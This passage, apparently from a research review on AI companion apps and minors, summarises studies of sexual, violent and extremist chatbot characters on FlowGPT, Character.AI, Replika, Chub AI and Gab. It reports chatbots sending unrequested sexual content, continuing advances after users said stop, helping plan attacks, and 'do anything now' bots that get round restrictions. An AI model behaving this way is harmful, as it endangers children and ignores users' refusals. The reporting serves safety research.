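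The tester gave a birth date in 2000, so the study doesn't show whether the apps would have turned away a 13-year-old who gave their real birth date. An adults-only check also wouldn't keep teenagers off romantic apps that accept them. Lovey Dovey, for example, has a teen rating in Google's store and advertises "exciting romantic chats". Public Citizen, an American consumer group, describes it as the most lucrative companion product of 2025.

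### Whether minors see the adverts and then use the apps

The library searches show that large numbers of adverts for sexual companions have run on Meta, but not how many of the people who saw them were under 18. Meta could partly answer this by publishing the self-declared ages of the account holders who were shown each advert, although children who had given an adult's birth date would be counted as adults.

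Records from real children avoid that problem. Revealing Reality, a British research company, asked children to download their TikTok watch histories, which list every video they have watched for up to two years. The data for January 2026 include sexualised videos shown to several 14- and 15-year-olds. Watch histories are better evidence of what minors see than any test account, although these findings too concern sexual content in general. Researchers could search the same files for clips of companion chats and for videos promoting the apps.

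Showing that an advert led a minor to use an app would also require records linking a click on the advert to a user account and its conversations. The companies may already have many of these records. Brigham and colleagues found that nine of the 30 apps declared in Apple's store that they used device identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites, and advertisers commonly use such identifiers to work out which advert led to a download. Without those records, the public evidence of minors going from an advert to a companion app is mostly anecdotal, like the account of the 14-year-old who tried Character.AI.

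## What user-made characters say: studies of FlowGPT and Character.AI

*When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when someone chats with a character on FlowGPT, a site where users publish chatbots they have written. It covers only chatbots with the NSFW label. Kieserman and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, but they read what creators had written, not what the characters replied.

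FlowGPT opened in February 2023 as a place to share chatbots of every kind. It wasn't designed for NSFW material, but chatbots labeled NSFW became common there. Users can choose which language model runs a chatbot and post their conversations publicly on its page. These public chats make FlowGPT unusually easy to study, since outsiders normally can't see what a chatbot has written to other people.

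### Search and ranking inside the platforms

Li and colleagues noticed that searching FlowGPT for "NSFW" gave different results on different accounts, so they prepared four. Two belonged to researchers who had spent more than a month following NSFW chatbots and talking to them, and two were new. On 22 May 2024 the researchers ran the search from all four accounts and merged the results into a list of 950 chatbots. They dropped those with fewer than 1,000 conversations, a non-English description, a broken link or no NSFW tag. The remaining 376 chatbots, made by 190 creators, had an average of about 70,000 conversations each.

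The paper doesn't report how the four lists differed. An account's history evidently changed its search results, but it's unclear whether a month of NSFW chats led to more explicit results or just different ones. If they were more explicit, a teenager who opens one such chatbot out of curiosity might find more of them in the next search. Researchers could check this by running the same search on a new account before and after a week of NSFW chats.

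A small number of characters get most of the use on Character.AI. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) examines just over three million characters collected between July 2024 and January 2025. About 48,000 of them (1.6%) accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. The crawl began with creators featured on the homepage and moved on to the accounts they followed, so the sample probably overrepresents popular characters. Even so, a company's staff could read 48,000 character cards, which would cover most of what its users talk to.

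It's harder to tell why those characters are popular. Homepage placement, a high search ranking and links shared on Discord all bring in users, and public counts don't show how many came from each. Kieserman and colleagues leave open how people discover characters and whether users who search on the platform behave differently from those who follow a link.

Some apps show sexual characters to users who haven't searched for anything. Rauh and colleagues found that the opening screen of Linky, one of the companion apps they tested, included character descriptions that suggested incest. Most of the profiles in its themed sections showed highly sexualised women. The tester also received unprompted messages from accounts that could have been people or AI characters. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a user who complained more generally that the feed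 kept recommending bots that didn't interest them.

### What the NSFW label covered on FlowGPT

Li and colleagues sorted the 376 chatbots into four types. Most (279, or 74.2%) were characters with an identity and a personality. Another 63 (16.8%) were story generators, which write scenes on request without playing a specific character. The rest were 21 "do anything now" chatbots, whose creators claimed to have removed the model's restrictions, and 15 image generators. Two chatbots belonged to more than one type. In their public chats, some of the "do anything now" chatbots answered questions about weapons and illegal hacking.

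Of the 279 characters, 114 came from fantasy worlds, fan fiction or internet subcultures. Sixty-four had a profession or were students, 59 were partners or relatives, 34 were friends, neighbours or colleagues, and six were strangers. Only 25 had hardly any identity beyond sexual availability or submission. Some characters counted in two groups.

FlowGPT hides the instructions that creators write, so the researchers asked each character who it was and what "we can do together". The second question was neutral, but 58% of the characters gave a flirtatious or sexual answer: 92 (33.0%) flirted or hinted at sex, and 69 (24.7%) proposed sex or described it explicitly. Another 107 (38.4%) suggested ordinary activities or adventures, such as swimming or watching a film, and 11 (3.9%) were cold or hostile.

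These shares describe one reply to a researcher's question, not the greeting that a user sees on opening the chat, so a character's label is a rather poor guide to what a user will see first. A character that first suggests a film may well turn sexual ten messages later, and some characters with ordinary suggestions may become explicit only if the user asks.

The avatars are easier to judge. Google's image checker rated 75 of the 376 (19.9%) as likely or very likely to be adult content, while Microsoft's put 52 (13.8%) in its two highest categories for sexual imagery. These avatars appear in the search results, so a teenager can see an explicit picture without opening a chat, but a platform can check each avatar once, before publishing it.

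### Sexual replies to users who wrote nothing sexual

Of the 376 chatbots, 160 had public chats, and Li and colleagues collected 307 of those chats. They split each chat into two texts, one with everything the user wrote and one with everything the chatbot wrote. They then checked each text for sexual content with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model they had instructed to look for explicit material, and with Google's standard moderation tool.

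| Who wrote something sexual | OpenAI detector | Google detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92 chats | 135 chats |
| Only the chatbot | 70 | 51 |
| Only the user | 18 | 36 |
| Both | 127 | 85 |
| Total | 307 | 307 |

The paper reports that only the chatbot was sexual in 22.8% of the 307 chats according to one detector (70 chats) and 16.6% according to the other (51 chats). These percentages understate how often the chatbot was sexual with users who wrote nothing sexual themselves, because the 307 include many chats in which the user did.

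The OpenAI detector found 162 chats in which the user sent no sexual messages, and the chatbot still produced sexual content in 70 of them (43%). The Google detector found 186 such chats, and the chatbot did so in 51 (27%).

In the same table, when the user wrote something sexual, OpenAI's detector rated the chatbot's side as sexual in 88% of chats and Google's in 70%. Avoiding sexual language clearly lowered the chance of a sexual reply but was far from reliable protection.

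The 43% and 27% figures are rough estimates. With so few chats, chance alone could move either figure by about seven percentage points, and probably by more, since several chats can come from the same chatbot. The detectors also make mistakes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human readers and 0 is no better than chance, the OpenAI detector scored 0.69 for sexual content in the chatbots' messages and 0.59 in the users'. When it misses a user's sexual message in a chat where both sides were sexual, the chat is wrongly counted as one where only the chatbot was sexual.

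The word "unrequested" is also problematic, because all these users had opened a chatbot labelled NSFW and some of them surely wanted what they got. A user can accept a sexual offer by typing "go on", which no detector would flag. Pooling the messages hides such exchanges, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It can also hide who started when both sides were sexual, and in some of those chats the chatbot may have gone first. The true share of chats in which the chatbot went first could therefore be higher or lower than the share in the table.

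Public chats are also an unusual sample. People chose to publish them, perhaps because they were funny or extreme, and may have kept their most intimate conversations private. The data are from 2024, and platforms have changed their models since. Nobody knows how old the users were. Some may have been minors, but the study can't show what a chatbot would write after being told the user was 13. Researchers can find that out only with test accounts.

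Still, the main pattern doesn't depend on the software. The researchers read 90 of the chats themselves and found sexual material from the chatbot in 49 and from the user in 34. It is quite ordinary for a curious 14-year-old who opens an NSFW character and types cautiously to get a sexual reply.

### Violence and insults came more from users

The detectors did much worse on violence and insults. For chatbot texts, the OpenAI detector's agreement with human readers was 0.24 for violence and 0.43 for insults. It found violence in 58 of the 307 chatbot texts and insults in 37, while Google's detector found violence in 15 and insults in 12. The two detectors disagree so much that none of these counts is much use as an estimate.

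The finding that users were more insulting and violent than chatbots is more believable than the size of the gap. In the 90 chats that Li and colleagues read themselves, insults came from 17 users and 11 chatbots, and violence from nine users and six chatbots. Both detectors also found violence more often in users' messages. Some people evidently go to these characters to abuse them, as the teenagers on Reddit who tormented chatbots did. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a harmless way to vent or may make such behaviour seem normal, and cite research on both sides.

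The study reveals little about racism because it merged two categories of harm, attacks on a person's identity and ordinary insults, whose definitions overlapped. Its results therefore don't distinguish a racist remark from a remark about someone's intelligence. Only one of the 90 chatbot texts fell under extremism, terrorism and organised crime, but this isn't evidence that extremist characters are rare, because searching for "NSFW" is a poor way to find them. Counts such as those by the analysis company Graphika are a better source.

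### What creators wrote on Character.AI

Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025, then sampled 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 at random, all in English. They read these characters' cards and analysed 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform. Unlike the FlowGPT sample, theirs wasn't limited to characters labelled NSFW, so it gives a better picture of what an ordinary user might find.

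| What the card set up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A relationship that could go either way | 32% | 43% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school or other educational setting | 20% | 14% |

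The "intimate" category includes husbands and boyfriends, but also characters with a secret crush on the user, so the 63% does not measure sexual content. The violent cards usually avoided graphic language. Many resembled romance novels, with a mafia boss, kidnapper or school bully whom the user was supposed to win over.

Power imbalance, violence and obsession were all more common among the popular characters. Users may prefer such stories, or the platform may have ranked them higher. The cards don't show which explanation is right, and the two effects probably reinforce each other, because a character that attracts many users is likely to be ranked higher.

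The weaker role usually went to the user, a pattern Lee and Joseph also found by another method. They asked two graduate students, who didn't know the purpose of the exercise, to each compare the user with the other people in 300 greetings. The students judged the user less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%, and more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. Lee and Joseph worry about women who spend a lot of time with domineering male characters, though they note that conventional romance fiction is full of such men. They consider the large majority of Character.AI's content relatively benign fan fiction, but warn that they studied only how people create characters, not how they use them.

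A character with a mild card may still give replies that aren't mild, especially when the card contains little text. In Lee and Joseph's collection, only 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition, the field for detailed instructions. For most characters, the model was given little more than a name, a greeting and perhaps a tagline, and it generated nearly everything else. The company's choice of model and filter therefore probably affected the replies more than the creator did.

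*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people who had tried to leave an AI companion, describes a participant who started a romance with a user-made character taken from a book she didn't know. The character seemed a gentleman at first, but later called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it brought up self-harm and suicide. The original character had a mental illness, so a reader of the book might have expected some of this.

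### Characters presented as minors

Kieserman and colleagues used a language model to identify the ages creators stated. An age was included in 344 of the popular cards (23%) and 157 of the random ones (16%). Among the cards with a stated age, 21% of the popular ones and 28% of the random ones had at least one character aged 13 to 17, and 4% in each sample had one under 13.

These percentages leave out every card without a stated age. Of all the cards, about 5% in the popular sample and 4% in the random one had characters stated to be 13 to 17. The paper's own table therefore contradicts the statement in its discussion that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly coded as underage. The real share of underage characters is probably above 5%, since many cards with no age have a school setting, although a school story can also be about teachers or adult students.

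A teenage character isn't a problem in itself. Character.AI still let teenagers use open-ended chat when the researchers collected the cards, and a 14-year-old may well prefer to talk to a character of the same age. The researchers assumed that a relationship with a character described as a minor was non-intimate unless the card suggested otherwise. They found cards that set up intimacy between a minor and an adult, and grouped these with incest as "taboo". But they don't give a number for that group, so we can't tell from the study how many characters sexualised children.

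They worry that nothing stops an adult from describing a character as a child and giving it flirtatious or sexual behaviour. They argue that this could make sexual interest in children seem normal, and that Character.AI's ban on child sexual abuse material may not cover characters that only hint at a young age. They want safeguards that apply when someone writes and publishes a character, as well as checks on the conversation.

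Such safeguards couldn't rely on the stated age alone. In a small experiment, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of a test character, each listing its age as 21 in one field of its card, and asked them how old they were. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused. They then made 50 copies with different ages in different fields. No single field consistently determined the answer, and the more the fields contradicted each other, the more often the character gave an age that appeared nowhere on the card. One of these test conversations took on intimate undertones, although the researcher had only asked about age.

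### Complaints about Replika's sexual messages

Not everything a companion writes comes from a creator's card. Replika's maker, Luka, designs the companion and lets each user customise it, so users aren't choosing characters written by strangers. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour in 154,315 reviews of Replika on Google's app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

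In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that the chatbot kept making sexual advances, often after they had told it to stop. Another 106 (13.2%) described unwanted photos or requests for photos, and 79 (9.9%) said the sexual behaviour began early, sometimes within the first few messages. In 85 reviews (10.6%), the app's controls had failed, and the advances continued after users marked replies as bad, typed "stop" or set the companion to be a friend or brother. About 40% of the reviews were too vague to show what had happened.

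Some of this behaviour was tied to sales. In 93 reviews (11.6%), users described a companion that started a romantic or sexual conversation and then offered a paid subscription to continue it. Some received a blurred picture and had to pay to see it clearly. A company that earns money this way has a reason to let its chatbot start these conversations, whatever the user has asked for.

The timing of the complaints also suggests that the company's decisions mattered. Their share of all reviews rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% in December 2022, when erotic selfies became available for male avatars too. (One sentence in the paper gives the peak as December 2023, which is after the data end.) Complaints fell sharply in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data and Luka restricted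 erotic role play. A change in the product is the simplest explanation for the fall, though press coverage of the scandal may have affected what people wrote in reviews.

Twenty-one of the reviewers said they were minors, including one who was in elementary school. They described disgust more often than fear. One reviewer reported that role play stayed sexual even after they told the chatbot they were underage. These reviews don't show how many minors had such experiences, because Google's reviews don't include ages and few reviewers mention theirs.

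App reviews are also a poor measure of how common unwanted advances are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched only for complaints, and even at the peak 97% of reviews were about something else. Reddit posts aren't a reliable sample of what chatbots write to people either. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual role play was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with the companions. But some of these forums ban explicit posts, and many people who enjoy sexual chats wouldn't want to discuss them with strangers.

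### Rules that leave room for romance

Kieserman and colleagues argue that safeguards should protect users, especially minors, from excessive sexual and violent content without shutting out people who want to write or explore romantic fiction. Many Reddit users already resented Character.AI's filter, and the researchers warn that tighter restrictions might drive people to sites with fewer rules.

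The warning is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how many people would move. The warning also applies differently to adults and minors. Some teenagers would probably follow the adults to an explicit site, but others might give up, especially if the site checked their age properly.

The researchers suggest letting users hide characters intended for intimacy, and adding tags and trigger warnings like those on Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction website. They acknowledge that people may overlook warnings and that there is little evidence on how well warnings work. Since nobody can review a chatbot's replies in advance, they also call for audits of the ones it generates.

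Li and colleagues want chatbots to produce explicit content only when the user wants it. Namvarpour and colleagues also want to build more consent into the conversation, and propose a safeword that always works, regular questions about whether the user is comfortable, and limits that the chatbot remembers from one chat to the next. These measures would have helped many of the people who complained about Replika.

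But consent is the wrong test for a minor. A chatbot that sends explicit material only after a clear yes would still send it to a 13-year-old who agrees, and plenty of curious 13-year-olds would. The platform has to block explicit replies to minors whatever they ask for, so it has to know roughly how old each user is.

A platform that blocks sexual content doesn't have to block romance as well. The most popular romantic theme that Lee and Joseph found on Character.AI was a school crush between two shy people, usually innocent. A platform could let a 15-year-old play out that story and still stop the character from turning it into a sex scene.

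## Who makes sexualised, racist and extremist characters

Kieserman and colleagues read thousands of character cards, but a card reveals little about its author. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025, also looks at the creators. Graphika, which analyses online communities for companies and public bodies, looked for characters that sexualise minors, characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, and characters that are hateful or promote violent extremism.

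### What Graphika counted

The analysts searched five of the most visited platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for characters active on 31 January 2025. They chose search terms for each platform and category.

To study the creators, the analysts collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots. The posts dated from August 2024 to late January 2025, and the analysts used software to group those with similar content. They also read public Discord servers, old threads from the anonymous message board 4chan, and posts from a network of X accounts about eating disorders and self-harm.

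| Category | Characters found |
|---|---|
| Sexualised minors on Chub AI | 7,140 under one label, about 4,000 under another |
| Sexualised minors on the other four platforms | More than 100 |
| Eating disorders and self-harm | No total given |
| Hate and violent extremism | No more than 50 on any platform |

Graphika reports more than 10,000 chatbot characters presented as sexualised minors. Nearly all of them were on Chub AI, which lets people share character cards as files and has since withdrawn from Australia. Graphika doesn't mention removing duplicates, so characters that carried both labels may have been counted twice. If there were more than about 1,200 of these, the true total is below 10,000. Graphika also gives a figure of "over 100" for the other four platforms, but it's unclear whether this is their combined total or the number on each.

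All five platforms had hateful or extremist characters, with at most 50 on each. They included six versions of Adolf Hitler and nearly a dozen of the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive. About a dozen more were degrading caricatures of Black or Jewish people, apparently written for users to abuse. At least three imitated George Floyd, the Black American whom a police officer murdered in 2020.

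### Limits of counting by label and search term

Counting characters by label finds only those whose creators describe them openly. Creators could label a character as a sexualised minor on Chub AI but had good reason to hide it on a stricter platform. The gap between 11,000 and 100 therefore partly reflects what each platform let people write on a character card. Graphika found creators disguising names and ages to get past moderators, and a keyword search would miss many of those characters.

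Labels can also mislead in the other direction, since a creator may attract users by adding a popular label that doesn't fit the character. The analysts didn't chat with the sexualised characters, so the count is based on what the cards offered, not on how the characters replied.

The ceiling of 50 is probably too low for Character.AI. Graphika compared it with "tens or even hundreds of thousands" of characters per platform, but Lee and Joseph collected about three million from Character.AI in the months up to January 2025. Graphika's analysts also tried only a sample of extremist keywords. An undated check by Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, found at least 36 Character.AI characters based on just two school shooters, 16 on the Sandy Hook shooter and 20 on the Uvalde shooter. Character.AI had also deleted some shooter characters shortly before Graphika's search, after a magazine reported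 them, so the search may have found fewer than usual.

Graphika's finding that these characters are rare is much more reliable than its figure of 50, because they would still be a tiny share of the platform even if the true number were ten times higher.

### Old networks, new forums and people working alone

Most people who make characters about eating disorders and self-harm come from online networks that existed long before chatbots became popular. These networks are most active on X and Tumblr, where members teach one another to make these characters and mainly discuss Character.AI.

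Some of the characters play a sympathetic friend. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one replied cheerfully that it was fasting too. Other characters play a harsh coach who insults the user for eating. Graphika suggests that the characters meet a social need, because members of these networks often say they joined to feel less alone.

True-crime fans also had an established community, with some members devoted to serial killers and mass murderers. They now write characters based on these killers. Most of the mass-shooter characters that Graphika found seemed to be for erotic role play, with the killings as a backstory. The Hitler characters tended instead to express his ideology.

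The communities that make explicit characters are newer and formed around the technology itself. Members meet anonymously on 4chan, Discord and specialised subreddits. Groups on 4chan have held weekly character-writing competitions since 2021. Members also rank new language models by how well they handle erotic role play, publish their chat logs, and vote on which characters to make next. Some competitions and polls have led to characters that sexualise children.

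A few members know a great deal about language models, and novices can ask for advice, copy somebody's settings or commission a character. Some creators connect their characters to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so responsibility for a character's replies can extend beyond the platform that hosts its card. They connect using access keys, which identify a customer's account. Graphika found eight services on 4chan that helped people get such access, and trading keys breaks the model companies' terms.

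In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the report, said that many of the platforms were small startups still working out how to deal with abuse. He thought harmful characters on platforms like Character.AI were probably due to a lack of resources and experience, not malice. This explanation is less convincing for Chub AI, where thousands of characters carried a label identifying what they were.

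Hateful characters with no erotic purpose seemed to come from individuals rather than communities. The boy whose parents told Yu and colleagues about his racist character fits this pattern, since he made it to amuse people he knew. But Graphika looked mainly at chatbot forums and public servers, so its data would not have included neo-Nazis writing characters together in a private group.

Deleting a creator's characters and closing their account may solve most of the problem when the creator works alone, but it does less against a community that keeps copies of its cards on other sites and holds a new competition every week.

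### Keeping minors out, and recommending freer platforms

Creators of explicit characters don't generally want teenagers to use them. Graphika found that those on Reddit agreed that people under 18 should stay off platforms with explicit content. Their motives seem to be partly selfish. Graphika summarises their view as being that minors are a "liability" for adult platforms. The discussion followed reports that Character.AI had tightened its filter after the suicide of a teenage user, so creators had reason to worry that another scandal would bring stricter filters for everybody.

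Graphika's summary of its key findings, however, lists the presence of minors among the questions on which creators disagree, and CyberScoop also reported a lack of consensus. The most likely explanation is that the agreement was specific to Reddit, while the summary also covers 4chan and Discord. Graphika gives no count of posts for and against.

Creators agreed less about characters that sexualise minors. Some on Reddit thought these went too far, but contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern.

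Creators can do little to keep minors away from their characters because they can't see who opens them or check users' ages. Many creators add warning tags borrowed from fan fiction. Graphika thinks these tags are meant to protect users, but they also make the material easier to find.

The same forums help people reach explicit platforms. Graphika sorted the Reddit posts into five themes, one of which was recommendations of services with fewer restrictions. Judging by their names, two of the eight subreddits were for people who had left Character.AI or wanted to use it without its filter. Users who would want minors kept out could still give the names of several explicit services to a 15-year-old who went there to complain about an interrupted scene.

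None of the teenagers Yu and colleagues quoted had found an app this way. Graphika doesn't report how large the theme was, how old the readers were or how many followed the advice. But its findings give some support to Kieserman and colleagues' warning that stricter filters might push people elsewhere. Forum moderators could ban the recommendations, though the platforms' names are easy to find in other ways. An age check on the explicit platform would also stop teenagers who arrived from an advert or a friend's link.

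### School-shooter characters on Character.AI

Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (December 2024) reported that Character.AI had many characters based on school shooters and on the children they had killed. Other characters put the user inside a school during an attack. The magazine could open all of these characters from a test account with a declared age of 14.

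One creator had published more than 20 characters, nearly all based on young murderers, and claimed they were for "educational and historical purposes". The characters were mostly presented as friends, siblings or children being babysat. The reporters also wrote in chats on the site that they wanted to attack a school, which triggered none of Character.AI's safeguards.

Character.AI's rules already banned "excessively violent" content and the promotion of terrorism or violent extremism. After Futurism emailed the company a few examples, it deleted those characters without answering. They included three of this creator's five versions of the Sandy Hook shooter. The other two stayed online, and so did the creator's account.

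In January 2025 Character.AI gave a fuller answer to Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025). It said it had removed the characters in the article. Users created hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, it said, and it moderated them with blocklists and in response to reports. It also planned to filter the characters available to minors and give minors less access to subjects such as crime and violence.

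The filtering didn't work well at first. In early February, Futurism's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025) reported that the platform had emailed a 14-year-old's account to recommend a character based on a recent school shooting.

A year later, the characters were still easy to find. In March 2026, Futurism searched the site for killers' names and found characters depicting at least 11 school shooters and other mass killers. One account had 24 characters based on real killers, with their names and photographs. CNN reporters separately found several school-shooter characters, including one that used a selfie taken by the Uvalde gunman.

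Character.AI seems to have blocked some names. When Gazetteer SF checked, characters based on an attacker who killed six people near Santa Barbara appeared to be unavailable, but in March 2026 Futurism found one. Either the block had lapsed or creators had found a way around it.

By 2026 Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors, so teenagers who gave their true age could no longer talk to these characters, but the change didn't remove the characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety deeply reactive. The company's handling of the shooter characters supports her, because the names of notorious killers are about the easiest thing to search for, and doing so wouldn't have required reading hundreds of thousands of cards a day.

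### Nazi and terrorist characters on Character.AI and Gab

Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, tested Character.AI. He talked to a character whose creator had described it as a senior commander of Islamic State, and it tried to recruit him. He also briefly created an Osama bin Laden character, which expressed extremist views.

According to The Independent, Hall noticed that the platform's terms banned users from submitting content that promoted terrorism but didn't cover what a chatbot wrote. A creator could therefore submit a short, fairly neutral card and let the model produce the propaganda.

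*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes similar tests. A character based on Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher who called himself a superfascist, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. Another, based on a family of far-right memes, rejected violence but praised a Nordic neo-Nazi movement. A third, whose name resembled that of the man who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, wrote nonsense about rainbow glitter.

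Allen found no evidence that genuine extremists had made any of these characters, and the creator of the Islamic State commander was apparently being satirical or provocative. He concludes that chatbots built by terrorists to recruit people are "more a spectre than a reality". That seems right for 2025, but a joke character can still give a sincere-sounding answer to a teenager who asks which group to join. The model receives the creator's description with no indication that it was meant as a joke.

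Gab, a far-right social network, is different because it wrote the characters itself. It launched 81 of them in January 2024, including one of Adolf Hitler, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*. A character described as a far-right nationalist claimed that race and IQ were biologically linked, and another encouraged Holocaust denial. The page for the Hitler character suggested questions that invited flattering answers, such as how he had improved life for German families.

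Gab soon had 91 characters. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default chatbot, when prompted to reveal its system prompt, listed the belief that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated. Because Gab had put the prejudice into the instructions, the chatbot was working as intended, and reporting a character to the company would achieve nothing. Gab had more characters than Graphika's upper limit for any of the five platforms it studied, though many of Gab's characters, such as Galileo and Charles Darwin, were not extremists.

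### The CNN and Center for Countering Digital Hate tests

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published tests of how ten chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. Eight were assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Snapchat's My AI. The other two were Character.AI and Replika.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland in November and December 2025 and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Claude's terms allow only adults, and Character.AI was closing open-ended chat to minors at the time, so the testers presumably gave an adult's age for some of their accounts on those two services.

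Each of the 18 scenarios had four prompts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. In the first two, the user hinted at thinking about violence, for instance by mentioning revenge on bullies and asking about famous school shooters. In the last two, the user asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. The testers ran each scenario twice, so the requests for help produced 72 responses per chatbot and 720 in all.

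The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused 49 of 72 requests, often because it connected them with earlier prompts.

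Character.AI helped in 83.3% of responses, or about 60 of 72. Perplexity and Meta AI both helped more often, but Futurism calls Character.AI the worst of the ten. Character.AI stood out for urging users to commit violence, which it did in seven cases. When asked how to punish a health insurance executive, it suggested using a gun before the platform's filter intervened.

The testers got this advice from Gojo Satoru, a hero of the Japanese comic and cartoon series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, not from a school shooter or terrorist character, so removing every extremist character from the platform wouldn't have prevented these replies. A shooter character might have given worse ones, but nobody ran the same test with one, and a single character can't represent the millions on the site.

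The 720 responses the testers collected are enough to show that most of these chatbots did not act on an obvious warning sign, and Claude's refusals show that a chatbot can. The tests don't quite show that a user could go from a vague violent impulse to a detailed plan within minutes, as Imran Ahmed, who heads CCDH, said in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). The testers had written the escalation into their prompts, so they measured whether a chatbot would detect it and refuse. Some of the information, such as a map of a school, is also easy to find with a search engine.

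Most of the companies responded. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI said they had already introduced newer models. The results are therefore a poor guide to how those assistants behave now. Character.AI pointed to its prominent disclaimers that characters are fictional, but these do not prevent a character from recommending a gun.

On 3 December 2026, ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that a coalition of American state and local prosecutors had urged AI companies to expand their safeguards. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the mosque attack, has tested whether 11 chatbots could draw a user with a grievance towards violence.

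### Whether few characters mean little exposure

A few characters can reach many people if a platform promotes them. Character.AI's counters roughly show how much people used the shooter characters.

| Character on Character.AI | Count shown |
|---|---|
| A Columbine shooter | More than 157,400 |
| The Sandy Hook shooter (most used version by one creator) | More than 27,000 |
| A six-year-old victim of a school shooting | Nearly 16,000 |
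| Median of all characters collected in 2025 | 733 |
| Median of the most popular English-language characters in 2025 | Nearly 29 million |

The first three figures come from Futurism and the last two from Kieserman and colleagues. The Columbine character was used over 200 times as much as a typical character, but less than a hundredth as much as a typical hit. Futurism calls these figures chats, while Kieserman and colleagues treat the site's counts as messages. If they are messages, and each user sent about 50, then roughly 3,000 people had talked to the Columbine character. But a few heavy users could have produced much of the total.

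Character.AI's homepage showed that character to the 14-year-old's test account, after it had begun recommending more school-shooter characters while the reporters were looking at them. Such characters were rare across the platform, but that offered little protection to a teenager who had already opened one.

The chat counts are more worrying for characters depicting sexualised minors. Five Chub AI cards that Graphika used as examples had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, and a JanitorAI character in the same category had 4.5 million. Graphika may well have picked popular examples, so these counts don't show how much people used the thousands of other characters. They do show that the number of characters is a poor measure of use, since the JanitorAI character had more than 16 times as many chats as the five Chub AI cards combined. None of these figures shows the users' ages.

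Extremist characters probably account for very few of the hateful remarks that children reported in the Australian survey, since few of those surveyed had ever used a companion chatbot.

Exposure also affects people differently. Allen (2025) argues in *You Talkin’ to Me?* that many people talk to murderer characters out of morbid curiosity or because they are fans of true crime, and he sees no reason to think that this generally leads to violence. He is more concerned about the rare users who are already unstable or isolated, because an agreeable chatbot may confirm a delusion.

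The clearest case Allen cites is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he went to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, after weeks of conversation with a Replika companion that went along with his fantasies. The companion was not an extremist character. Allen also quotes Matt Kriner, who studies digital extremism, as saying that would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine shooters as chatbots and talked to them. Users could keep these characters private, and a search like Graphika's, which covers only public characters, would not find them.

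## Character.AI: from content filters to a ban on open-ended chat for minors

Besides deleting characters, Character.AI tried several other safeguards, most of them for minors, before it closed open-ended chat to under-18s altogether.

| When | Safeguard | What the company wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | Filters on replies | Sexual content for users of any age |
| October 2024 | Tighter limits for under-18s | Sexual conversations with minors |
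| From late 2024 | Removal of many characters | Chats with characters that broke the rules |
| December 2024 | A separate model for under-18s, with filters on both sides of the chat | Sexual and violent replies, and messages that invite them |
| March 2025 | Weekly reports to parents | Use that parents knew nothing about |
| October 2025 | Age assurance and a two-hour daily limit | False ages and long sessions |
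| 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Harm from the conversations themselves, even mild ones |

### Filters, deletions and a separate model

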